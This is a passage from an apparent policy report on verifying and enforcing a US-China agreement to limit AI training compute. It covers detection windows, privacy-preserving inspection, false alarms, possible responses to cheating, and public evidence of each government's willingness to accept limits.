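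Their argument works best for a high compute threshold, because few ordinary projects look like a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. But 79 chips could reach the MIRI draft's limit within a year, so inspectors enforcing it would have to look into many ordinary businesses and laboratories. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, could make control harder. If governments keep lowering the threshold as algorithms improve, AI compute could move towards the dead zone, as satellites did.

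Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments should regulate behaviour when they cannot verify limits on a technology. For example, they could ban certain AI-assisted attacks instead of certain AI systems. Other governments could observe an attack without inspecting anyone's data centres, but they could respond only after the damage was done, which would be too late against a breakout.

### How better analysis can make inspections less acceptable

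Better technology can let inspectors learn more from less access. Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that this makes inspection easier to accept only if a government can control what a monitoring tool collects and prove to the other side that it has done so. A camera's view and resolution can be fixed, but a human inspector can look around, and the host cannot check what the inspector remembers even if it confiscates the inspector's notes. Vaynman expects AI analysis to make agreements less likely, because the inspected government would not know what the other side's algorithms could infer from the data.

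Daley shows how this could become a feedback loop. Suppose B reports each week how busy its chips are. A's analysts combine the reports with satellite images, job advertisements and purchase records, and work out when B's next model will be finished. B then provides less data, so A becomes less certain that B is complying. Politicians in A who oppose the agreement use this uncertainty to demand more access, which makes B more afraid of spying. Better AI analysis may help A detect cheating with less data, but it also makes the remaining data more revealing. B also has to consider what future AI systems could learn from reports that A has stored.

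Daley does not estimate how strong these effects are, and they need not lead to collapse. The result depends on whether detection or military advantage grows faster. In the earlier illustration, t_max was 50% when A gained 0.3 in a race for every 10 points of detection. Suppose a new method of analysis doubles the detection that A gets from the same access and triples the military advantage. The gain per 10 points of detection rises to 0.45, and t_max falls to 33%, barely enough to deter a restrained B. If the method instead tripled detection and doubled the advantage, t_max would rise to 75%, enough to deter even a tempted B.

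For this reason, Daley wants inspection systems to separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and to let the inspected government check what the systems collected, kept and passed on. Daley calls this filterability, and considers it conjecture whether anyone can achieve it against a hostile state.

### Proving compliance without revealing the data

One traditional solution is a neutral inspectorate that tells each government only whether the other is complying. Coe and Vaynman point out that both sides have to trust the inspectorate, and Iraq's experience shows that a government can infiltrate one.

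Harack argues in *AI Verification* (2026) that software can do better than human inspectors. With privacy-preserving verification, a government runs an agreed test on its private data and shows the other side only the result and evidence that it ran the right test on the right data. Both governments can read the whole test program beforehand to make sure that it keeps and transmits nothing else. Harack concludes that the United States and China could verify a treaty without giving up their secrets.

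Nuclear researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a method in which inspectors compare a warhead with a "golden copy" known to be genuine. An information barrier lets the equipment take sensitive measurements but keeps them from the inspectors. The paper proposes adding a mask of unknown composition, so that even the recorded measurements would not reveal the design. Inspecting AI training is harder because every new run is different and there is no golden copy to compare it with.

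Some of the technology for AI already works between cooperating organisations. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated a system that let each party inspect the code before it ran on the others' private data. Such systems can use confidential computing, a feature of recent Nvidia chips that protects data while the chip processes it. Harack thinks this protection is probably good enough for commercial AI models but would not rely on it for state secrets, because it was not designed to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

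Harack proposes a design for an agreement between great powers that is similar to the recomputation schemes. It uses cryptographic commitments and a secure neutral data centre that both governments oversee. The inspecting government may also have secrets to protect. A test of whether a model can help make biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and a government that saw the test in advance could train its model to pass.

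If such a system worked, it would raise t_max, because inspectors could check more without learning more. It would also make refusals more informative, since an honest government would have less to fear from inspection. But it would be hard to convince both governments that the system is secure. A government worried about espionage may suspect that its rival knows of a flaw nobody else has found.

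### What could still leak

A zero-knowledge proof hides only what its designers meant it to hide. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for proving the results of commercial AI services, lists what outsiders could still learn, including how much customers use the service, how long a model's hidden reasoning is, when each part of an answer arrives, and when the company updates the model. A treaty system could hide some of these details, but a rival that learned when every model was updated could track the pace of a country's AI development.

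The result of a check can also reveal information. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) warns that a protected system's outputs can disclose more than its users intended, even if the original data never leave the protected hardware. Checks may also be too slow. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) examines whether checks can be both quick and private, and cites results showing that some computations that draw on outside data cannot be checked quickly even when privacy is not required.

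Repeated reports reveal more than single ones. Suppose B proves every week what share of its computing capacity went to training, without revealing anything about the models. If the share rises from 20% to 60% for two months and then drops, A can guess that B has finished a large new model. B could reveal less by reporting only that it stayed below the treaty's limit, but A would then find it harder to add up unexplained compute from month to month, which A must do to rule out a slow, secret training run.

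Cryptography cannot hide a data centre's power use or heat from an outside observer. B could keep its power use constant by running meaningless work on its chips, but it would have to pay for the electricity and prove that the extra work was harmless. Timing is easier to disguise. For example, the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose would release data on a fixed schedule.

An adversary could use a register of data centres as a list of targets. Vaynman considers this kind of exposure unavoidable, because the other side needs the revealing information to verify the agreement. The largest data centres are already visible from space, so registering them reveals little. The MIRI draft's register would reveal many more sites, because it includes clusters as small as just over 16 H100s.

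The trade-off is probably hardest to avoid in the search for undeclared chips. A proof about declared chips does not show that a military base has no others, and inspectors who searched the base could see everything else there. Koopmanschap and Barten, who studied whether verification is technically possible, accept that legal, commercial and sovereignty objections may stop inspections before technical limits do. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran avoided this conflict. It provided for close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but, in Coe and Vaynman's account, none of military bases. A compute agreement with the same gap would be easier to sign, but a government planning a breakout could hide its chips on military bases.

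## What happens after cheating is detected?

Suppose an informant leads government A to a hidden cluster on one of government B's military bases. The discovery doesn't undo the training that B has already done, so A still has to respond. When B decided to cheat, it had to guess whether A would find out in time and whether A would then act. Much of the research on verification doesn't cover that response. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, end their analysis once inspectors have found a violation, and leave open what response would deter one.

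### How long A has to respond

Gan derives the response window from the time B would need to catch up with A. A starts the pause six months ahead. If B secretly resumes its research while A remains paused, B takes 12 months to catch up, twice the length of A's initial lead. B initially gets 81% of its progress by learning from A's methods. As the gap closes, B has less left to learn from A and has to rely on its own slower research.

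If the pause is due to last longer than B's catch-up time, A keeps its lead only when

time to detect + time to restart < B's catch-up time.

The catch-up time shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding chips, which they may use to serve customers or do safety research. In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months. If B starts cheating a year into the pause, it has four times as much compute as at the start, and its own research runs twice as fast. A's best model is still as far ahead of B's, but B can now close the gap in 8.61 months.

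| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Can the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | No |

A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring to deter a government that is equally tempted to cheat. In Gan's example, neither government will pay for more than 0.056 findings a month, so the agreement needs a window of at least 6.89 months. The window falls below that length at month 18.9.

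A fixed deadline for detection can therefore become useless. Suppose the treaty requires inspectors to discover cheating within a year, which is soon enough at the start. If B begins to cheat in month 12 and inspectors find out ten months later, they have met their deadline, but B overtook A more than a month before they found out.

Gan also calculates how long the agreement could hold under other assumptions.

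| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| A needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| A needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| B has as much compute as A and learns nothing from A | Never holds |

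Matched safety research makes the pause safer and so more valuable to both sides. Each side then has less reason to cheat and is willing to pay for more monitoring, which reduces the shortest workable window to 5.44 months. Cheaper monitoring lets governments keep up with a shrinking window for longer. After month 31.8, the 36-month pause in the example would end before B could catch up, so Gan's calculation no longer applies. In the last row, B catches up in 4.4 months, which is too short even on the first day.

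All these dates fall well short of the five-year pause in Plan A, but they are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last, because Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration. Gan also assumes that every finding is true, and that B gains a decisive advantage as soon as it overtakes the paused A. Gan's simulation gives a reason to doubt the last assumption. If B cheats from the first day and A waits out all 36 months, B overtakes A. But A does research much faster once it restarts, and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field, in month 39.6. B's lead is decisive only if B can use it before then.

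### Would A really restart?

Discovering a breakout in time helps A only if it is willing to resume its own development. In Gan's model, A restarts if

(1 − p₂)χZ > (c − d) + (p₂ − p₁)Y.

The left side is what A recovers by restarting. Z is the value of controlling advanced AI, χ is the share of that control A expects from a race, and p₂ is the chance of catastrophe when both countries advance. The right side is what A loses by restarting. Development costs c and pausing costs d. Restarting also raises the chance of catastrophe from p₁ to p₂, and A values its survival at Y. In the example, the left side is 0.6 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.2 and the right side is 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8, so A restarts.

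B cannot observe most of these quantities. In the example, the chance of catastrophe in a two-sided race is 40%. If A privately believed it was above 53%, A would rather fall behind than restart, so its threat would be a bluff. A therefore has a reason to understate its fear of a race. But A may already have described that fear at length to persuade its own public and B that they need an agreement.

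The deterrence calculation in Gan's example assumes that B is certain A will restart. If B instead thinks A would restart with probability r, B sees a p × r chance that A both detects the cheating in time and restarts. A restrained B will comply only if this is at least 32%. At the minimum level of monitoring, any doubt makes cheating worthwhile. A can compensate for B's doubts with more inspections, but only up to a point. With the most intensive monitoring that both governments would pay for at the start, p is 49%, so B still has to think there is at least a 65% chance that A would restart.

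Gan also replaces the example's risks with much higher ones based on the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which an immediate race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe and a completed pause 2.3%. At first A would not respond to a breakout, so no amount of monitoring could deter B. Safety research during the pause gradually lowers the risk of a race, and A's threat to respond becomes believable after 6.1 months. The agreement can then hold only until month 10.4, when the window becomes too short. In a milder version, a race carries a 28% risk. A's threat is believable from the first day, but the pause is worth so little that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much.

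A more limited restart might be easier to believe. In Gan's simulations of a leader facing a racing follower, the leader normally spends 50% of its compute on making models more capable and 5% on safety. If it instead spends 5% on capabilities and 25% on safety, it still keeps its lead, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 80% to 41%. These simulations start without a pause, so the numbers would differ for a government answering a breakout, but they suggest that A has options between standing still and racing at full speed. However, about three quarters of the remaining risk comes from the follower, which A's caution doesn't restrain.

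### What does an ambiguous alarm prove?

Real inspectors will sometimes be wrong. Suppose that a monitoring system raises an alarm in 57% of review periods if B is cheating and in 5% if B is honest. How A should read an alarm depends on what it believed beforehand. If A thought there was a 5% chance that B was cheating, the chance after an alarm is

(0.05 × 0.57)/(0.05 × 0.57 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 38%.

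If A had started at 30%, the same alarm would raise its estimate to 83%.

| A's estimate beforehand | After no alarm | After one alarm | After two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 38% | 87% |
| 30% | 16% | 83% | 98% |

Under Gan's payoffs, this difference could change whether A restarts. If B is cheating, A gains 0.4 by restarting instead of waiting. If B is honest, restarting destroys the agreement and A loses 1.5. A should therefore restart only if it is at least 79% sure that B is cheating (1.5/1.9). After one alarm, the suspicious A restarts and the trusting A waits, although both have seen the same evidence and reasoned correctly.

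If A is suspicious, an honest B has a 5% chance in each period of being drawn into a race by mistake. If A is trusting, a cheating B can expect to go unpunished after the first alarm. If A waits for a second, independent alarm, the chance that a cheating B sets off both is 0.57 × 0.57 = 32%. That is just enough to deter a restrained B, but deterring a tempted one requires a 57% chance. B also doesn't know how suspicious A is, so it cannot be sure how many alarms A will tolerate.

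Prior beliefs affect how people interpret political acts as well as technical evidence. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down for safety. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quoted Chinese experts who saw the American debate about slowing down as an attempt to contain China. The article appeared in the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, and may not reflect what China's leaders privately think. But an official who shared this view could easily see an American request for an inspection as another attempt to contain China.

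More accurate alarms would make prior beliefs matter less. If the false-alarm rate were 0.15% instead of 5%, a single alarm would raise the trusting A's estimate to 95% and the suspicious A's to over 99%, and both would act.

Instruments can reach rates this low in tests. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports a false-alarm rate of about 0.15% after a day of monitoring, based on 2,000 runs with no training to find. If inspectors repeated such a test every day, they would have a 42% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The paper's method avoids this by accumulating evidence over time, which keeps the total risk of a false alarm below a chosen limit however long inspectors watch.

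*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses a simpler safeguard. Its monitor measures the electric current a chip draws over short windows and raises an alarm only when three out of five consecutive windows look suspicious. In a day of tests, it caught all 188 episodes of undeclared work, usually within about three seconds. It raised no false alarms while the chips were generating text and at most four while they were idle.

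These tests measure instrument errors, so they do not cover a clerk who enters the wrong serial number or a company that breaks the rules without its government's knowledge. Baker and colleagues list ambiguous findings and determining who was responsible among the open challenges for verification, though they think both may be manageable. They also point out that a cheater will choose the method inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors have a 90% chance of noticing forbidden work on declared chips but a 20% chance of finding a hidden cluster, B will use the hidden cluster, and the chance of detection will be 20%.

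### Comparing the responses

A can respond to an alarm in several ways. The ratings below are judgements based on how each response works.

| Response | Who must act | Speed | Cost to A | Is the threat believable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection | Inspectors, with B's consent | Days | Low | Yes, but B can refuse |
| Graduated penalties | A treaty council or a group of governments | Days for extra monitoring, months for sanctions to hurt | Rises with each step | Yes for small penalties, less so for large ones |
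| Resumed development | A alone | Weeks or months | Development costs and a higher risk of catastrophe | Only if B thinks A fears losing more than racing |
| Trade throttling | A, and other countries that supply B | Weeks to impose, longer to slow B's research | Lost trade and retaliation | Doubtful if B can retaliate |
| Automatic hardware restrictions | Nobody, once the system is in place | Seconds to a few months | Low, unless the alarm is false | Yes for declared chips, no for hidden ones |

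A challenge inspection is most useful as a second test. If A sees a 38% chance that the other side is cheating, an inspection can give it enough evidence to act on the suspicion or dismiss it. Under the MIRI draft, an accused government must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues say even five days may be too long. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 hidden chips could complete a training run at the draft's limit in about three days. The procedure is therefore better suited to investigating a gap in the records than to responding to a training run already under way.

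If B's explanation is unconvincing, the draft's council can require more monitoring, order B to give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. But the United States and China can veto these penalties, so the council could hardly use them against anyone but smaller members.

The first steps on such a ladder are believable because A loses little by taking them. They also do limited damage if the alarm was false, so a government that is only 38% sure of cheating can reasonably demand extra monitoring, even though it would not restart a race. But each step takes time. If B starts cheating in month 12 and A finds out six months later, A has 2.6 months left for the explanation, the inspection, any penalties and the restart.

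Sanctions also punish a breakout without stopping it. In the private-type example, a restrained B gains 0.7 from a successful breakout. If A has a 57% chance of detecting the breakout and responds only with sanctions, the sanctions must reduce B's payoff by at least 0.7/0.57, or about 1.2, to deter it. That is more than the value of survival in Gan's example. To deter a tempted B, they must reduce its payoff by 3.5, which is more than the whole agreement is worth to it.

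The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) relies on penalties of this kind. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), violators can lose access to peaceful nuclear technology and face diplomatic isolation, and the United Nations Security Council can impose sanctions. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty because of "extraordinary events", and tested its first nuclear weapon three years later. Governments still disagree about whether its withdrawal was legal. Penalties would be even harder to impose on the United States or China, because both can veto Security Council resolutions.

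A government that is caught might also leave the agreement lawfully. Finke recommends that members give four months' notice before withdrawing, which is less than most of the 86 agreements in the study Finke cites require. The four months are meant to let the remaining members stay ahead of a country outside the agreement that is starting to build large data centres. The same rule could harm A after a breakout. If A had to wait four months before restarting, it would need a window of almost 11 months, and Gan's figures imply that the agreement could hold only until about month 4. A treaty would therefore need to let a member restart at once after a confirmed violation.

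### Trade as a threat

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a deal that binds both countries. A government could also use similar pressure, such as cutting off exports of chips or other goods, to punish a violation.

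The two uses differ in how quickly they have to work. A government can keep up pressure for years to start negotiations, but after a breakout the pressure has to affect B within the response window, and an export ban does not remove the chips B already has. In Gan's simulations, halving the growth of B's research capacity, a rough stand-in for hardware restrictions, lengthens the catch-up time only from 12 to 13.3 months. Halving the rate at which B learns from A's methods lengthens it to 14.9 months. If A discovers a breakout, protecting its algorithms may therefore delay B more than stopping its chip exports.

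A threat to restrict trade is also hard to believe if the country making it fears the consequences. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argues that fear of trade disruption had already changed American export policy. The Trump administration agreed to give China access to AI chips and got little in return, and the article adds that China did not want them. If that is right, a threat to withhold the chips would have little effect. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*, a runner-up in a 2026 essay contest, points out that China can apply trade pressure too, by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that electronics and magnet makers depend on. It also notes that companies have rerouted their supply chains to avoid American tariffs.

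The threat also depends on having something left to withhold. If the United States has already banned sales of its best chips to China, it cannot threaten to ban them again, though it could offer to lift the ban in return for compliance. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes the United States as torn between making deals with China and strictly enforcing its technology controls, and predicts a middle path. Outsiders would find it hard to predict which approach the United States would take after a violation.

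### Responses that nobody has to decide on

The other responses all require a government to accept some loss in a crisis, and B may hope that A won't. Hardware restrictions could remove that decision. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests that a violator's chips could switch themselves off or lose their licences to run. Aarne and Petrie point out that if chips only report on their work, an agreement depends on retaliation, which would probably include the other side no longer complying. If the chips also enforce the rules, B's declared chips stop working whether or not A is willing to retaliate.

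Automatic restrictions cannot work on chips that lack the necessary hardware, and a government planning a breakout would prefer to use those chips. A could still punish B for a hidden project by shutting down B's declared chips, but B's companies and public services may depend on them. The penalty would be severe, and disastrous if the accusation was false. With the 5% false-alarm rate used above, a system that shut down B's chips after every alarm would do so in one out of 20 review periods even if B was honest. B might therefore refuse to install the system or prepare a way around it.

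A simpler method is to cut the power. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as the most reliable last resort for declared chips, because a data centre's operator can switch them all off from a single point. But the operator is normally subject to B's laws, so A can rely on a shutdown only if its own inspectors or a trusted third party can reach the switch.

Governments could reduce the danger of false alarms by making the response automatic only for events that are hard to mistake, such as an expired licence or a broken seal, and leaving statistical evidence to inspectors. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) applies a similar idea to the limits themselves. Wagman, who has chaired the risk group of the international body that combats money laundering, wants the two countries to agree in advance on warning signs that would require them to slow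 down, including unusual increases in the use of compute. If they also agreed in advance on how to respond to cheating, A would have less to decide in a crisis, and B would have less reason to gamble that A would hesitate. But someone would still have to judge whether an increase in compute use was unusual, and a government that wanted to avoid a confrontation could decide that it was not.

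## What is known of American and Chinese resolve?

Whether American or Chinese officials would act on a warning sign depends partly on how much their governments want limits on AI. Outsiders can judge this from what each government says, what it has done at some sacrifice to itself, and what analysts infer. A government can easily say things it doesn't mean, and even acts that require sacrifice reveal its intentions only when a government with other intentions would not do the same.

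Neither the American nor the Chinese government has ever had to comply with a limit on AI compute, so the evidence mainly concerns whether each would accept one. There is little evidence on whether either would then comply or respond to cheating.

### What the two governments have said

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. After the first meeting, in Beijing, China announced an AI dialogue as a formal outcome. The United States had still issued no matching statement when the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* appeared.

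On 20 September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents. The two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Trump and Xi approved the idea in Washington that week, and both governments put it in writing. The Chinese list of outcomes, in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (Xinhua, 2026), includes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents.

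*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts, which are almost identical except that the American one refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides had agreed to use this term, but the Chinese text uses "AI". Berkowitz adds that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. Both texts commit the governments to talk, and neither mentions a limit on compute.

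The American and Chinese accounts of the November meeting in Shenzhen differ. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told an interviewer afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. China's official account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention an agreement on military decisions. The claim of a military agreement therefore rests on Bessent's spoken remarks.

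| Subject | American account | Chinese account | In writing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue (September) | Next exchange "by November" | Next exchange "in November" | Yes, from both |
| Incident channel (September) | Agreed | Agreed | Yes, from both |
| Humans in military decisions (November) | Agreed, according to Bessent | Not mentioned | Not in China's account |
| Human control of AI in general (November) | Bessent stresses military decisions | Xi calls for it | Yes, from China |
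| Limits on compute | None | None | No |

Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI in Shenzhen, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), but Xinhua's account does not mention them. On the same day, Trump told other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The two positions are compatible if Trump would accept rules with China alone, but he has not publicly described any such rules.

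Even a written military agreement would not limit compute, because a government could keep humans in charge of its weapons and still train models of any size. The agreement would also be hard to verify, and Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work.

### What each government has done at a cost

The United States has given up chip sales to slow China's progress. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions again, extending them to chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies can rent. These controls are good evidence that the United States will forgo sales to stay ahead, but poor evidence about whether it would accept limits on its own compute, because a government that wanted a mutual limit might also restrict chips to gain bargaining power.

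The United States still lets China buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 with a licence. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of them because China was trying to build its own chips, which he thought were "probably many years behind". If he is right about the reason, China is accepting worse chips now to depend less on the United States later. A government would want chips that Washington cannot cut off whether it was planning a breakout or only feared another embargo.

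China has also kept talking without getting relief from the chip controls. It agreed to the incident channel even though those controls were not up for negotiation, and Xi met Trump days after the new restrictions. This counts against the simplest suspicion, that China discusses AI safety only to obtain American chips. But China had other reasons to keep relations friendly, including an arrangement to cut tariffs on $30 billion of trade.

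Neither government has publicly taken the steps that would best show its willingness to accept limits, such as delaying a large training run at the other's request or letting the other's inspectors into a major data centre.

### The case that China would cheat

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue against AI arms control in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank. They say China favours international AI controls for two reasons. First, it intends to cheat. In their view, American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies could ignore it. Second, China is behind in advanced models and chips, so it gains if everyone else slows down.

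Their evidence for the first claim is indirect. They say China has taken the benefits of trade agreements and used its power to avoid the obligations, and they compare China with Germany after the Treaty of Versailles and with the Soviet Union. They present no evidence of what Chinese leaders plan to do under an AI treaty. China's calls for AI rules don't settle the matter, because a government that was sincerely worried about AI would make them too.

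The German example supports a different worry, about governments' resolve to respond to cheating. Dodge and Hochberg recount that other governments knew Germany was violating the treaty but lacked the will to stop it. This is a reason to ask what the United States would do if it caught China cheating on an AI agreement, as well as what China would do if it thought nobody was looking.

The difference between the two legal systems is a problem whatever China's leaders intend. A Chinese engineer who discovered a secret project would have less protection than an American engineer, and no independent court could order the government to stop. Dodge and Hochberg say that American institutions ruled out any cheating on past arms treaties. That claim is too reassuring to apply to a future agreement, because American law lets presidents limit or delay what they tell Congress about some covert action.

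Dodge and Hochberg also call it a "category error" to count and cap AI like a type of weapon. The same model can draft a legal brief and a phishing campaign, with no change that an inspector could see. This argument comes from a section that, according to a note at the end, Anthropic's AI model Claude largely wrote and the authors edited. They say computing time, trained models and engineering talent are unsuited to inspections or ceilings.

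Dodge and Hochberg are right that a chip count cannot show what a finished model is used for. But they also want the United States to deny China chips, cloud access and even "the chips already in the wild", which requires knowing where chips are and who is using them. If governments can do that well enough for export controls, compute is at least partly countable. A treaty would also need access inside China, and their doubts about that are more convincing. They concede that current export controls leak, citing three men charged in Singapore over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips and at least eleven Chinese entities that sought restricted chips through cloud services.

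They would use America's advantage to pull further ahead. They cite estimates that American control over key supplies could last five to ten years, and think good policy could make it last ten. Someone who believed China might keep an agreement could use the same estimate to argue for negotiating while the United States still has something to offer.

### Reasons to doubt American commitment

The same standard raises doubts about the United States. In February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Trump has said that beating China is the main thing in the AI race. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Even while praising the military agreement, Bessent said American laboratories had to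 stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

These statements fit a government that does not want limits better than one pretending to want them, since a stalling government would try to sound interested. They could also be a bargaining position. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes American officials discussing guardrails with China while Trump rejected them in public. A president willing to accept a limit might hide that to get better terms, just as a Chinese leader unwilling to accept one might praise AI safety. Anyone who discounts Xi's friendly words because they are easy to say should also discount some of Trump's hostile ones.

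A sincere American promise might not survive the next election. In May 2025, the Trump administration rescinded a Biden administration rule controlling the worldwide spread of AI chips, two days before it was due to take effect. In 2018, Trump also withdrew from the nuclear agreement that the Obama administration had made with Iran. His party lost the midterm elections in November 2026 (The National's *Trump begins China visit marked by high-stakes talks on war and trade*, 2026), and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) consider Washington's shifting politics a threat to the current calm.

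A ten-year agreement signed at the end of 2026 would span the US presidential inaugurations of 2029 and 2033. If each incoming administration had an 80% chance of keeping it, there would be a 64% chance that both kept it. A new president could also favor limits more than Trump does. China has had the same leader since 2012, which makes sudden reversals less likely. But if Xi or a successor did change course, China has no opposition party or independent legislature to resist.

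Export controls give Beijing another reason for doubt. If the United States tightens them while proposing a limit, Chinese leaders may conclude that the limit is meant to make America's lead permanent. Chinese state media and commentators already interpret American diplomacy this way. Asia Times reported in July 2026 that they thought Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and that they expected more controls to follow. They argued that China should respond by becoming self-sufficient. Some Chinese experts quoted in the Global Times saw even the American debate about slowing down AI as an attempt to contain China.

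American analysts have a similar theory about China. *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, interprets Xi's talk of "strategic stability" as an attempt to extend the trade truce and buy "time and strategic space". Each side's commentators suspect the other of negotiating out of weakness. Both could be right, but neither theory is based on direct knowledge of what the leaders want, and state media may say what Beijing wants foreigners to hear.

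Governments may also talk for reasons that have little to do with limits. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that, according to former American officials, the talks could give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. China could hope to learn the same about the United States.

### Evidence that an agreement might be possible

Salib and Goldstein, who proposed using trade pressure to bring China to an agreement, think that China will not accept permanent second place. If they are right, China might still accept an agreement, depending on its terms. An agreement that froze chip production at 2026 levels would leave Huawei making less than 4% of Nvidia's output, by Epoch AI's estimate. A common limit on training runs would be more attractive to China, because Chinese developers could draw level with American ones by reaching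 it.

Dodge and Hochberg also think China is behind, but they expect it to welcome controls for that reason. The two views are compatible as long as the controls mainly hold back the United States. If a ceiling bound both countries equally and came with strict inspections, China could accept and comply under Salib and Goldstein's argument, whereas Dodge and Hochberg expect it to cheat. Proposing such a ceiling would also test the United States, because a government that refused any ceiling under which China could catch up would be seeking a lasting advantage, as Beijing suspects.

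Some Chinese scholars are hopeful about cooperation on AI. A Fudan University (2026) analysis of the May summit describes the long-term prospects as promising. An article from Tsinghua University points to growing agreement about safety among the heads of AI laboratories in both countries, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Liang Wenfeng of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Company leaders can influence their governments but cannot commit them to a treaty.

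The most relevant joint work is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that organises international meetings on AI safety, published it on 24 November. The twelve authors, who include American, Chinese and other researchers, examine how the two countries could turn broad goals into specific claims that someone can check. For example, an inspector cannot check a promise to develop AI responsibly, but could try to check a claim that no training run in a certain data centre exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP last month.

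Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary ways to verify such claims, based on oversight, on proofs and on infrastructure. They also consider how the two countries could research verification methods that both would trust. They propose to develop the methods further, test them, and involve public authorities and industry, in preparation for more capable AI that may require more ambitious measures. They acknowledge that some of the methods are much less mature than others.

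The researchers do not speak for their governments, and neither government has yet adopted the agenda. The paper is evidence that American and Chinese experts can agree on the problem and how to work on it. It is weak evidence about either government's resolve, because a government that intended to cheat would lose nothing by letting academics write about verification. A government that paid for joint tests at its own data centres would give stronger evidence of its resolve.

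### How to tell willingness from delay

A government that uses talks to gain time wants to keep building while the other side waits for a result. The most informative acts are therefore those that would delay such a government or reveal what it is building. The likelihoods in this table are judgements.

| Observation | If the government would accept limits | If it is gaining time | Public record in December 2026 |
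|---|---|---|---|
| It attends talks and calls for human control of AI | Likely | Likely | Both have done so |
| It promptly reports a serious incident at one of its own laboratories | Fairly likely | Unlikely unless the news is already out | No known case |
| It allows a trial inspection at a leading data centre | Possible, if the inspection protects secrets | Unlikely, except at a minor site | None announced |
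| It accepts a temporary mutual limit while talks continue | Fairly likely | Unlikely, because it would lose the time it wanted | None announced |
| It still supports the same limit after its position improves | Likely | Unlikely | Too early to judge |

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a government would accept limits. Such a government would agree to a trial inspection half the time, and one that was gaining time would agree 10% of the time. If the government agrees, the observer's estimate should rise to

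(0.5 × 0.5)/(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 83%.

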